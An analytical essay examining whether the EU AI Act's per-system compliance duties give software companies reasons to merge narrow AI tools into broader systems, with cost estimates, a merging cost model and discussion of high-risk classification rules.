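# Do per-system compliance costs push AI developers toward consolidated general-purpose models?

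## Systems, models and what a rule attaches to

AI laws differ in what they apply to, and many attach duties to each AI system, meaning each product that a company puts into use. The company has to test the product, document it and, in sensitive areas, show that it meets legal requirements before selling it. A company with twenty products may have to do this twenty times, even if they are small and similar. Some companies might then find it cheaper to combine their small tools into one broad system that runs on a general-purpose AI model, the kind behind ChatGPT. If per-system rules have this effect, rules meant to make AI safer would reduce the number of narrow, single-task tools, which some people think are the safer kind.

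A software company might sell twenty narrow tools to retail chains, each built separately. One sorts job applicants' CVs, another plans shifts, another runs credit checks on shoppers who want to pay in instalments, and others do jobs such as forecasting stock or routing delivery vans. If a new law requires separate approval for each tool, the company must assemble twenty files and run twenty sets of tests. Before adding a twenty-first tool, it must consider whether the tool will earn enough to pay for another approval. Sooner or later, someone on the product team will suggest selling a single assistant that does all twenty jobs and submitting one file.

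Real law is less sweeping than that. The EU AI Act reserves its heaviest product duties for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software, tools for managing workers and credit scoring as high-risk, but it classes most AI systems as posing limited or no risk. The stock forecaster presumably is not high-risk. Twenty approvals is therefore an upper bound, and many real companies could need only three or four.

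### What the company sells

The shift planner contains a model, a trained network that takes in expected sales and puts out staff numbers. Before a shop manager can use it, engineers have to add a screen, a connection to the payroll database, rules about rest periods and a manual. The model and these additions together are the system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It defines a model as trained parameters and an architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. The EU AI Act relies on a similar distinction. Its recital 97, an explanatory passage, describes models as essential components that "do not constitute AI systems on their own" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 97*).

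Lawmakers have not always distinguished AI systems from AI models. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or a closely related term and 43 of an AI model. Many of the model definitions rely on the word "system" or cover only a subtype. This confusion affects who is held responsible when something goes wrong. In a Chinese case over AlienChat, an app that produced obscene material, the court attributed the fault to the app's developers rather than the underlying model because system-level components had elicited the material.

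The other distinction is between narrow and general-purpose AI. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes how each is built. Engineers traditionally build a narrow tool by choosing a task, collecting examples labelled with the right answers, and training a model to reproduce those answers. A new task usually means starting from scratch. Engineers train a general-purpose model without a specific task of this kind in mind, for instance by hiding words in a huge quantity of text and having the model fill them in. They can then adapt that one model to CVs, shifts or credit by prompting it or by further training, called fine-tuning. This common core, which twenty traditional models would lack, makes a single assistant for all twenty jobs look practical.

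A product can be narrow even when its model is general-purpose. The company could take a general-purpose model, wrap it in an interface that accepts only CVs, and sell it only for sorting applicants. Wang and colleagues would still class the model as general-purpose, but the product would be a narrow tool, which here means any system that a company builds and offers for one task or a small fixed set of tasks, whatever model it contains. An AI agent that handles all twenty jobs would typically also count as a system in the legal sense, according to guidance from the European Commission, because agents usually have some form of interface.

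Duties also depend on whether a company provides or uses the tool. The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the AI Act's definitions. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The software company is the provider of its CV screener, and a supermarket chain that buys the screener is the deployer. If the software company's own personnel department also uses the screener, the company is both. If the screener runs on a model from OpenAI, OpenAI is the provider of the model, and the software company is still the provider of the system.

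A provider that owns many tools has an incentive to merge them. If twenty small vendors sell one tool each, someone still has to write twenty compliance files, but no vendor has multiple tools to merge.

### Four things a law can count

The unit of regulation is the thing a duty attaches to. It can be a system, a model, a use or a company, and rules of each kind already exist.

- System: under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that this particular system meets the Act's requirements (how the provider's stated purpose affects the count is a separate question).
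- Model: under California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, meaning a general model trained with a very large amount of computing power.
- Use: in Colorado from 1 January 2027, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains, an organisation must give people notice when a tool that processes their personal data materially influences a decision on matters such as hiring or lending.
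- Company: SB 53 also obliges a frontier developer with large revenues to publish a single framework on how it manages catastrophic risks across all its frontier models, and New York and Illinois have since taken up similar approaches, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026).

Regulators outside AI have long had to choose what a rule attaches to. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that US pharmaceutical rules apply primarily to individual drugs, while the rules for many financial institutions depend on features of the institution, such as its size.

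Suppose the software company merges its twenty tools into one assistant on one model. The number of systems and the number of models both fall from twenty to one. The number of uses stays at twenty, because the assistant still screens applicants and checks credit, and the number of companies stays at one. A duty per system therefore gives the company a reason to merge, but a duty per use or per company does not. A duty per model would also give it a reason to merge, at least on paper, but the existing example covers frontier developers and would not apply to a company that trains small models for shift planning.

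Legislatures can change what a rule attaches to. Colorado's 2024 act regulated "high-risk" AI systems. In May 2026 the state repealed it and substituted rules on the use of automated tools in consequential decisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes. Any company that had planned to merge tools to reduce its Colorado paperwork presumably lost much of its reason to do so.

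Companies have some incentive to redraw the boundaries of whatever unit a rule attaches to. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that a training-compute threshold would tempt developers to keep models just below it. They concede that a company-level rule could tempt firms to spread their research spending over several corporate entities, though they think the law already has good ways to deal with that. Models are also hard to count because developers keep adjusting and combining them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that continual learning could make the idea of "the model" as a single artifact even more outdated. Merging products in response to per-system duties would be another way to redraw boundaries, and not necessarily a dishonest one.

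### Three meanings of consolidation

People use "consolidation" for changes in products, in models and in sellers. Product merging replaces several narrow tools with one system that does all their tasks. Model sharing keeps the products separate but builds them on the same underlying model. Market concentration means that a market's sales pass to fewer firms. Say that the software company has nine competitors with ranges like its own. Then each kind of consolidation can happen while the other two do not:

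| What happens | Products the company sells | Models inside them | Companies in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Product merging only | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Model sharing only | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| Market concentration only | 20 | 20 | 3 |

The company can merge its products without sharing a model by putting one screen in front of its twenty old models and adding software that passes each request to the right one. It can share a model without merging products by replacing the old models with one general-purpose model and leaving the price list unchanged. Customers then still buy a CV screener and a shift planner, and may not notice the change. Concentration can happen without any engineering if seven competitors give up, perhaps because they cannot afford the approvals, and their customers move to the three remaining companies.

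Per-system duties give companies a direct incentive only to merge products. Twenty systems that share a model still need twenty approvals, although sharing may save some of the work behind each one. High approval costs could also drive small vendors out of business without changing any surviving product. So neither a rise in the largest firms' market share nor a count of products running on the same few models is good evidence that companies are merging products to save on compliance. The hypothesis about general-purpose models covers two rows of the table because it involves companies both merging their products and using one broad model underneath.

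### The argument as a chain

For per-system duties to push a company in that direction, five claims have to be true of the same company under the same law:

1. The duties recur for each system.
2. The part that recurs is large, compared with what the company pays only once and with what a tool earns.
3. Merging lowers the number of systems that the law counts.
4. Merging adds less cost than it saves.
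5. Companies notice the saving and act on it.

The argument requires all five of these to hold. All five sound plausible for the twenty-tool company, but each could also fail there.

Most of the company's tools may be too harmless to need approval, so it would rarely have to repeat the compliance work. It may also write one good template and need only an afternoon for the eighteenth file. And a regulator may ask for evidence on all twenty uses of the single assistant.

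Merging can also add to the compliance burden. Wang and colleagues argue that evaluators know what to measure in a task-specific tool but have no clear target in a general-purpose model, so testing the assistant may be harder than testing the tools it replaced. If the company trains its own general-purpose model and builds the assistant on it, the EU's duties for models apply in addition to those for systems, under recital 97. Licensing a model from someone else would avoid much of that. Merging the stock forecaster with the credit-check tool might also bring the forecaster under the stricter rules for credit checks.

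The software company might deal with the approval costs without merging its tools, by dropping the least profitable ones, raising its prices or no longer selling in that jurisdiction. Or it might have merged them even without the law, because one general-purpose model had become cheaper to maintain than twenty old ones. An observer who saw only that the tools had been merged would then wrongly attribute the decision to the law.

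An argument that needs five plausible claims to all be true is weaker than it seems. If each claim has an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about a third. These figures are only illustrative, and an average hides differences between vendors. The argument could hold for a vendor with fifteen credit products and fail for one whose products deal with things as different as CVs and delivery vans.

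Nobody appears to have measured the effect directly. Doing so would mean tracking companies' product ranges before and after a per-system duty took effect, comparing them with similar companies outside the law's reach, and separating the effect of compliance costs from other reasons for merging products. Colorado might have provided part of such a comparison, but the state replaced its 2024 act before implementing it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) examines the related question of which entity in the development chain a law should target, and warns that enforcement against individual application developers might miss the largest firms, but it does not measure product merging.

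The evidence is therefore indirect. It consists of estimates of compliance costs, the wording of the laws, and the record of industries such as medical devices, where companies already seek approval product by product. Each source bears on one or two of the five claims, but none tests all five together.

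## What compliance costs per system, and when merging tools saves money

Before merging any tools, the retail software company needs to know which compliance costs recur with each new tool, how large they are, and how much extra testing a broader system would need. It could use published estimates for the EU AI Act to work out the per-tool cost to within a factor of about four, but it would have to guess how much extra testing is needed.

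### What the Act asks of a high-risk system

*The AI Act* (Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues, 2022) lists the seven requirements that a high-risk system must meet: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy together with robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must also have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products, carry out the conformity assessment, and enter the system in an EU database. Once the system is on sale, the provider must monitor it and report serious incidents.

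A company pays a firm-level cost once, however many tools it sells. It pays a per-system cost again for each separate system, however many uses that system has, and a per-use cost for each intended use, whether or not the uses share a system. The Act does not sort its duties this way, and most of them mix at least two kinds of cost. For a CV screener that the company might merge with a credit checker, a plausible split looks like this:

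| Duty | Firm-level | Per-system | Per-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | Procedures, staff training, audits | | |
| Risk management | A common method | Keeping one risk file current | Working out how applicants or borrowers could come to harm |
| Data governance | Rules for handling data | Records of the data used | Checking that the data suit CVs, or credit |
| Technical documentation | A template | Description of design and components | Test results for each task |
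| Record-keeping | | Building the logs | |
| Information for users | A template | One manual | A chapter for each task |
| Human oversight | | Controls to interrupt the system | Deciding who reviews a rejected applicant |
| Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | | Security testing | An accuracy measure and test data for each task |
| Conformity assessment | | The assessment itself | |
| Registration | Registering the provider | Entering each system | |
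| Monitoring after sale | A reporting procedure | Collecting faults and logs | Watching the results of each task |

Much of the difficult compliance work must be done separately for each use. The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) expects human oversight measures to fit "the intended use of the AI system", and its list of accuracy work includes calculating an established measure for the task. A single assistant that assesses both job applicants and borrowers would still need separate accuracy figures for each group. But merging the tools would spare the company a second security test, software description and conformity assessment.

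### Where the published figures come from

Most of the figures in circulation come from that one study. According to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), the think tank and two consultancies carried it out in late 2020, before the Commission published its proposal. They used a hypothetical average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks that five requirements would create, estimated how many minutes each would take, and priced the time at €32 an hour. The labour came to 343 hours, or €10,977. Bought-in data, security testing and part of a staff member's time raised the total to €29,277 a year, about 17 percent of the development cost.

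The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment gives a much lower headline figure, about €10,000, although Commission staff started from the same numbers as the study. They counted €2,763 for data, €4,390 for documentation and €3,627 for information to users. They left out €10,733 for robustness and accuracy, because they reasoned that a company following normal practice tests its product anyway, and €7,764 for human oversight, because they expected the system's users to pay for it. Adding these two items back gives exactly €29,277. The staff then subtracted about a third for work that companies would do even without a law, which left €6,000 to €7,000 per application. They also treated the sum as a cost of developing an application, whereas the study treats it as a yearly cost. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, warned readers to treat the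 two documents as separate sources because of differences like these.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published that November with a proposal to simplify EU digital law, reuses the same numbers. Its figure of about €8,000 per system is the sum of the 2021 items for documentation and information. The total for all providers, €100 million to €500 million a year plus around €100 million for verification, also dates from 2021. Staff had assumed that the rules would cover 5 to 15 percent of AI applications.

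Industry groups cite sums ten to forty times as large. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (March 2026) puts the cost to a smaller company at up to €319,000 at first and up to €150,000 a year after that. DIGITALEUROPE attributes the €319,000 to the Commission's impact assessment, but it comes from the supporting study, where it is the top of the range for first-year costs at a company with 50 employees, one product and no quality management system. In the study's breakdown, only about €28,000 of that is for the product, to cover its documentation and an outside review. The rest pays for setting up and auditing systems for quality and information security, and for a full-time compliance officer. The study's yearly figure is €71,400, and DIGITALEUROPE gives no source for its €150,000.

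The association also cites a €600,000 estimate from a 2025 study for the German AI Association. This estimate includes about €100,000 a year for dedicated compliance staff, more than €200,000 for outside certification, and 10 to 20 percent of managers' time.

Analysts have disagreed since at least 2021 about whether compliance costs should include setting up a quality management system. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* (2021), a press release from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Mueller said that a smaller company deploying a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. CEPS replied that he had probably just added its estimates of €330,000 for setting up a quality system and €71,400 for a year's maintenance. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff had left the quality system out because most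 companies making AI systems already have one, so counting it would be "misleading". Whether to count it seems to depend on the company, since a manufacturer of medical scanners has had such a system for years, but a young firm selling shift-planning software to supermarkets may never have needed one.

Bauer Group's *Effort Assessment & Go/No-Go* is an undated planning page from a single company, so it is weak evidence but a useful comparison. It budgets 268 to 536 hours of initial work for a high-risk system that the company assesses itself, a range that includes the study's 343 hours. But Bauer Group prices an hour at €120, and most experts at the study's workshop thought the study's €32 rate was too low for AI specialists. At €120 an hour, the study's 343 hours would cost about €41,000.

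| Estimate | Date | Amount | What it covers | Quality management system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, supporting study | Late 2020 | €29,277 a year | Five requirements, one system | Left out |
| Same study | Late 2020 | €193,000–330,050, then €71,400 a year | Company of 100 staff certifying its first product | Counted |
| European Commission, impact assessment | 2021 | About €10,000, or €6,000–7,000 after usual practice | Three requirements, one system | Assumed to exist |
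| Mueller | 2021 | Up to €400,000 | One high-risk system at a smaller company | Counted |
| European Commission, staff document | November 2025 | About €8,000 | Documentation and information, one system | Left out |
| Same document | November 2025 | €100–500 million a year | All providers of high-risk systems | Left out |
| DIGITALEUROPE | March 2026 | Up to €319,000, then up to €150,000 a year | A smaller company's first high-risk system | Counted |
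| Bauer Group | Undated | €32,000–64,000, then €12,000–25,000 a year | One self-assessed high-risk system | Counted, at 40–80 hours |

Estimates of compliance costs can depend heavily on the method used. Pellegrino and colleagues estimated the cost of complying with the Act for an imaginary company with 150 employees and revenue of €23.2 million. When they applied the study's percentage to the company's whole revenue, they got almost €4 million. When they instead priced the software subscriptions and working hours that compliance would require, they got €301,200, or €229,444 with help from publicly funded support centres. They also pointed out that the study leaves out risk management, because its researchers finished before the Commission had written that duty into its proposal.

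All of these figures are forecasts. Companies do not yet have the full set of technical standards that would define an acceptable file. According to the European Commission's guidance, if a provider follows the European standards, its system will be presumed to comply. Without the standards, Commission staff expected costs to rise by about 34 percent, an average from a small survey in which many respondents gave no figure. The standards ran late, and the European Union cited the delay when it amended the Act in 2026.

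The forecasts also don't cover how companies would respond. The UK Government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticises the EU study for adding up compliance costs without considering their effects on markets. One such effect would be companies redesigning their product ranges to avoid the costs.

### How much of the cost recurs

Commission staff wrote in 2021 that most of the additional fixed costs "occur for every new application". CEPS stressed that costs fall for new products once a company has its quality system. The two statements are compatible because a company buys the quality system once and can then spread its cost over its products, but each product still needs its own file.

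A low estimate of the per-system cost is roughly €10,000. This includes the study's figures of €4,390 for documentation and about €5,600 for security work, and treats data, accuracy and human oversight as per-use costs. A high estimate is €37,500, based on the study's example of a company that takes its product to an outside assessor. Documentation in that example costs €10,000 to €30,000 and the assessor's review costs €3,000 to €7,500, so the high estimate adds the top of both ranges, though it probably includes some per-use work. Most high-risk systems will not need an outside assessor, so the typical cost may be nearer the low end.

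For a company's first tool, this recurring cost is small compared with the cost of the quality system, which the study estimates at €180,000 to €292,550 for a company of 100 people building one from scratch. With twenty high-risk tools, the recurring cost would reach €200,000 to €750,000. Per-system costs therefore seem large only for companies with many products. Commission staff assumed in 2021 that most small and medium-sized firms produce one or at most two AI applications a year, which would leave them very little to merge.

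### The condition for merging

Let n be the number of high-risk tools, F the firm-level cost, s the per-system cost and e the per-use cost. If the company keeps its tools separate, compliance costs

F + n(s + e).

If it merges them into one system that does all n jobs, it pays s once. It still pays e for each use, and it takes on a new cost, g(n), for testing and documenting the breadth of the system:

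F + s + ne + g(n).

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one leaves (n − 1)s − g(n). Merging may also make the product more expensive to build or worse at some of its jobs, and the company has to count that loss as well. (Cheap general-purpose models could turn the loss into a gain.) So merging pays when

(n − 1)s > g(n) + any loss in build cost or quality.

F and e drop out of the comparison because the company needs the quality system, and has to show that the credit check works, whether it sells twenty tools or one assistant. Most of the public debate over the Act's cost is about F. A company that reads about a €319,000 bill may reasonably decide to stay out of the high-risk market altogether, but that figure has almost no bearing on whether it should merge its tools.

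F may rise with the number of products, for instance if auditors take longer over a longer list, and that increase belongs in s. Files also get cheaper with practice, and if every file after the first costs half as much, the saving from merging halves too. And e cancels only if the authorities ask for the same evidence on each use inside the assistant as they would for a separate tool. If they accepted less, merging would save more, but the extra saving would come from documenting each use less thoroughly.

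### Twenty tools, three systems

What follows is an illustration with invented round numbers. Suppose all twenty tools are high-risk and s is €30,000. Suppose also that whenever two functions share a system, the company must test them together, at a cost of €1,000 for each pair. It might have to check that a shopper's missed payments never influence her job application, or that retraining the shift planner has not changed how the assistant reads CVs. A system with m functions contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Leaving out F and e, the company's options cost:

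| Systems | Functions in each | Files | Pair tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | €600,000 | €0 | €600,000 |
| 10 | 2 | €300,000 | €10,000 | €310,000 |
| 5 | 4 | €150,000 | €30,000 | €180,000 |
| 4 | 5 | €120,000 | €40,000 | €160,000 |
| 3 | 7, 7 and 6 | €90,000 | €57,000 | €147,000 |
| 2 | 10 | €60,000 | €90,000 | €150,000 |
| 1 | 20 | €30,000 | €190,000 | €220,000 |

Compliance costs far less for one assistant that does everything than for twenty separate tools. But it costs 50% more than for three medium-sized systems, because the number of pairs of functions grows roughly with the square of the number of functions, while the saving on files grows only linearly.

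The best size follows from a little calculus. Write k for the cost of testing a pair. In a system with m functions, each function carries a share s/m of the file and k(m − 1)/2 of the pair tests. A larger m lowers the file share and raises the testing share. The sum is smallest where the two effects balance, at s/m² = k/2, which gives

m = √(2s/k).

With s at €30,000 and k at €1,000, this is the square root of 60, or between seven and eight functions. The formula does not include the number of tools, so a company with 200 tools would still want systems of about eight functions. Merging all 200 into one system would cost €19.9 million, compared with €6 million for leaving them separate.

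Because of the square root, the dispute over the size of s matters less than one would expect. Cutting s from €30,000 to €10,000 reduces the best size from between seven and eight functions to between four and five. The cost of a pair test matters just as much, and nobody has estimated it:

| | k = €100 | k = €1,000 | k = €5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = €10,000 | 14 functions | 4 to 5 | 2 |
| s = €30,000 | 24 to 25 | 7 to 8 | 3 to 4 |

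On these numbers, per-system costs favour some merging, but far less than one model for everything, and only when a developer has many products. With ten tools or fewer, and the same costs of €30,000 and €1,000, a single system is cheapest. Four tools would cost €120,000 as separate systems and €36,000 as one.

Four is a realistic number, since most of the retail company's tools are probably not high-risk. If only the CV screener, the shift planner, the credit checker and one other tool need files, merging those four would save money. Merging the other sixteen as well would save no further files, because tools like the stock forecaster never needed one, and it would add 184 pairs to test. The total would be €220,000, which is €100,000 more than merging nothing. The company might also have to pay e for sixteen uses that had not incurred it before, if the law treats the whole assistant as one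 high-risk system.

### How fast testing grows with breadth

The result depends on testing costs growing faster than the number of functions. Suppose each function added to the assistant costs a flat €5,000 to check. One system would then cost €125,000, and three would together cost €175,000. No split would cost less than the single assistant, however many tools the company had.

The little evidence available does not settle which is closer to the truth. An experienced standards manager told the study's researchers that a more complex system "could easily double or triple the time" an assessor needs. If a twenty-function assistant only tripled the cost of a file, it would cost €90,000, less than any arrangement in the table. But the manager was talking about complex products in general, and twenty unrelated functions may be different. Pellegrino and colleagues thought that the number of data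 sources, the volume and type of training data, the number of algorithms and the number of end users would predict compliance costs better than development cost does. All of these tend to rise as functions are added, which suggests at least steady growth in compliance costs but does not establish the steeper growth assumed in the pair tests.

How much testing a merged product needs would depend largely on how engineers build it. If they put a single interface over twenty existing models and keep the data separate, most pairs of functions cannot affect each other, and an assessor might accept a short argument instead of a test. If one general-purpose model does all twenty jobs, changing its training or instructions for one job can alter its behaviour on another, so the case for testing pairs is much stronger. A company that merged only to save on compliance files would therefore have some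 reason to keep its narrow models and wrap them in a common product. It would then have a broad product but no general-purpose model, whereas the consolidation hypothesis predicts both. A shared model needs some other justification, such as lower development costs.

### Economies of scope

Economists have a name for savings of this kind. John Panzar and Robert Willig called them economies of scope, and the two developed the theory with William Baumol in their 1982 book *Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure*. Economies of scope exist when one firm can make two goods for less than two specialised firms would spend making one each. In symbols, where C is the cost of producing given amounts of the goods x and y:

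C(x, y) < C(x, 0) + C(0, y).

The simplest source of savings is a fixed cost that several products can share, such as a quality management system. At the study's lowest price for one, twenty single-tool companies of 100 people each would spend €3.6 million in total, while one company of that size with twenty tools would spend €180,000. This gives large firms an advantage over small ones and so may encourage market concentration, but it doesn't give a large firm any reason to merge its own products.

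The merging condition applies the same test one level down, to systems inside a company. Take a system with a functions and another with b functions. Combining them saves one file and adds a × b new pairs to test, so it pays only if

s > k × a × b.

In the illustration, merging two systems with five functions each saves money, because the 25 pair tests cost €25,000 and eliminating one system's file saves €30,000. Merging a system of seven functions with one of six does not, because the 42 pair tests cost more than the eliminated file. In this example, there are economies of scope between small bundles of functions and diseconomies between large ones.

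In 2021, Commission staff reasoned that because most costs recur with each application, the costs "do not provide economies of scope to the larger companies", and offered this as some reassurance for small firms. This holds as long as large companies keep their applications separate, but the staff did not consider that a company could merge two applications into one and pay the per-system cost s only once. The rule therefore does offer an economy of scope to any firm with several tools and the means to combine them.

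### Tools that do not earn their file

A company can also avoid a per-system cost by giving up the system. Under the rule on Bauer Group's planning page, a product does not go on sale in the EU if compliance would take more than 15 percent of what the product is expected to contribute over three years. By the page's figures, compliance for a high-risk system would cost between €68,000 and €139,000 over three years, including initial work and yearly upkeep. The system would have to contribute roughly €450,000 to €930,000 over that period to stay under the limit. Many narrow tools for a single industry would presumably contribute less than that.

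Merging can make a tool like that viable. In the illustration, it costs €30,000 plus its per-use work as a separate system, but only €6,000 plus the same per-use work as the seventh function of an existing system. Per-system duties may favour broader products most strongly in such cases, because the company must either add a feature or have nothing to sell.

Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, describes a manufacturer whose production line kept stopping at night because animals set off the safety barriers. The company developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people, looked at what the Act would require, and abandoned the project. Bonefeld-Dahl heads DIGITALEUROPE, was arguing for looser rules, and does not name the company. Still, the decision is easy to believe, at least for a company with no other AI product to which it could add the camera.

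She also describes a large carmaker whose employees create 300 small apps a week on an internal AI platform. She fears that each could count as a new generative AI model needing its own documentation. An app built on an existing model is normally a system, not a new model, and most apps that speed up office work would not be high-risk. If all 300 were high-risk, and each cost the Commission's figure of €8,000, the bill would be €2.4 million a week. Rather than pay that, a company would close the platform or try to have all of it treated as a single system.

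### Updates to a merged system

The calculations so far are for a product that the company assesses once and then leaves unchanged. AI products change often, and in a merged system an update to one function may require the company to reassess all of them.

Suppose that each of the twenty functions gets one significant update a year, and that after each update the company must retest the function with every other function in the same system. The company reopens a file twenty times a year under any arrangement, so only the cost of retesting pairs differs. Separate tools have no pairs to retest. In the single assistant, twenty updates with nineteen pairs each cost €380,000 a year, which equals the saving from merging and so cancels it after twelve months. In the three medium-sized systems, retesting costs €114,000 a year and cancels the saving in just under four years.

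If each function gets u significant updates a year and the company plans over T years, the best size becomes

m = √(2s / (k(1 + 2uT))).

With one update a year and a three-year plan, it falls from between seven and eight functions to about three.

The company could save money by releasing all twenty updates on the same day. It would then reopen one file a year and test each pair once, for €190,000. But a correction to the credit checker might have to wait months for the shift planner's new version, and part of the harm from that delay would fall on customers who need the correction.

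It is uncertain how often an update would reopen the file. In November 2025 European Commission staff still planned to write guidelines on "substantial modification". Makers of medical devices have worked with a similar concept for years without much clarity. *Commission Staff Working Document Cost-savings* (2025) describes the handling of changes to certified devices as unpredictable, with "no agreed criteria" for which changes are substantial. A software company facing the same uncertainty would have good reason to keep a tool it updates every month in a separate file from tools that hardly change.

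## How the EU AI Act counts merged and split systems

Merging two tools avoids a separate compliance filing only if the law counts the result as one system. The EU AI Act mostly does, but its expensive duties fall on high-risk systems, so a company first has to establish whether its product is high-risk. A company could therefore redesign its products either to reduce the number of filings or to keep them out of the high-risk category.

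### From stated purpose to high-risk system

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is under product-safety law, if the AI is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device, or is itself such a product, and that product has to pass an outside assessment. The second is under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The retail software company's CV screener and credit checker would be high-risk under Annex III.

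The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe how a provider should apply the list. In outline:

1. The provider states what the system is for. This is its intended purpose, and the instructions, sales material and technical documents all count as statements of it.
2. The provider compares that purpose with the listed uses. If one matches, the system is high-risk by default, even if it has other purposes and even if a person takes the final decision.
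3. The provider checks whether the system qualifies for an exemption under Article 6(3), which covers minor tasks.
4. If it does not, the provider has to meet the requirements for high-risk systems before putting it on the market.

The provider does all this itself. National market surveillance authorities can check the result and fine a provider that misclassified a system to escape the duties.

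The guidelines matter a good deal for merging and splitting, but they are still a draft. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the original deadline given in Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems*. The consultation closed on 23 July, according to the compliance firm Secure Privacy, which expected a final version by the end of the year. None had appeared by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act.

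### When the duties start

The duties for listed uses start on 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved these dates back from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 because the standards and the national authorities were not ready.

Products already on the market get a longer reprieve. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type without a file until it makes a significant change to the design. (Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

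This reprieve favours separate tools. If the retail company redesigns its credit checker in 2028, only the credit checker needs a file, and the CV screener keeps its reprieve. In a merged assistant, the same redesign would presumably end the reprieve for every high-risk function at once. Merging old tools after the deadline would also almost certainly count as a significant change, so the company would trigger the duties it was hoping to reduce. This alone may mean few compliance-driven mergers of existing tools in the first year or two after December 2027.

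### Selling a narrow tool as a general one

Suppose a company makes software that marks pupils' essays. The software is high-risk because evaluating learning outcomes is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The company could add a few other writing functions, call the result a general-purpose assistant, and mention schools as one of many places to use it.

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, expect some companies to present high-risk systems as general-purpose models to reduce their obligations. They call this "avoision", a legal term for conduct that keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. In their comparison, a company that markets its product as an education tool must meet all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If it presents the same technology as a general-purpose model, it has at most the duties for models with systemic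 risk, which they consider lighter. The product would still reach the same schools, with potentially the same effect on pupils.

This incentive could be stronger than the saving on files, because the developer would avoid the high-risk duties instead of spreading them over more functions. It would also apply to a company with only one product.

The evidence that companies do this is thin. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there is little documented avoidance of the Act so far, since it is new and companies are still working out their response. They rely partly on precedents from other areas, such as seed producers who used radiation and chemicals to create crops that fell outside the EU's definition of genetically modified. In a footnote they add that the education case may already be happening, because companies that describe their AI as general-purpose also offer it to schools. But a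 company whose model was useful for teaching would offer it to schools even without the Act.

Another problem with the argument is that the lighter duties apply to models, whereas a school uses a system. That system is classified by its intended purpose, however general the model inside it may be. The manoeuvre therefore works only if a vague description keeps the listed use out of the intended purpose.

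Paragraphs 11 and 12 of the draft guidelines would prevent that in most cases. If a provider presents a system as broadly usable and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes the use. If the essay company's website showed a teacher using the system to mark essays, forbidding marking in the terms would not keep the system out of the high-risk category. The company would have to state the same concrete limits everywhere.

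On this reading, a very general product is a poor way to save on compliance. If the retail company advertises "AI for everything your shop does", the product's intended purpose might stretch to deciding which staff to promote, or to other listed uses that the company never planned or tested. It is hard to see how anyone could write a file for an open-ended set of uses. The company would do better to sell a merged product with a closed list of named functions, which is still product merging but falls well short of one model for everything.

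BSA, the software companies' trade association, objected to these paragraphs in September in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026). It argues that no provider can technically rule out every foreseeable high-risk use of a general-purpose system, so the draft would classify systems by what they can do rather than what they are for. BSA wants the Commission to delete the wording about feasible and foreseeable uses.

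BSA overstates what the Commission is asking for. The Commission's draft would require a provider to exclude high-risk uses clearly in its written materials and in how it sells the product, but not to make those uses technically impossible. Still, the complaint has some basis in the Act, which defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies and has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose that people can be expected to try. The Commission's wording would treat some uses as intended merely because they are foreseeable.

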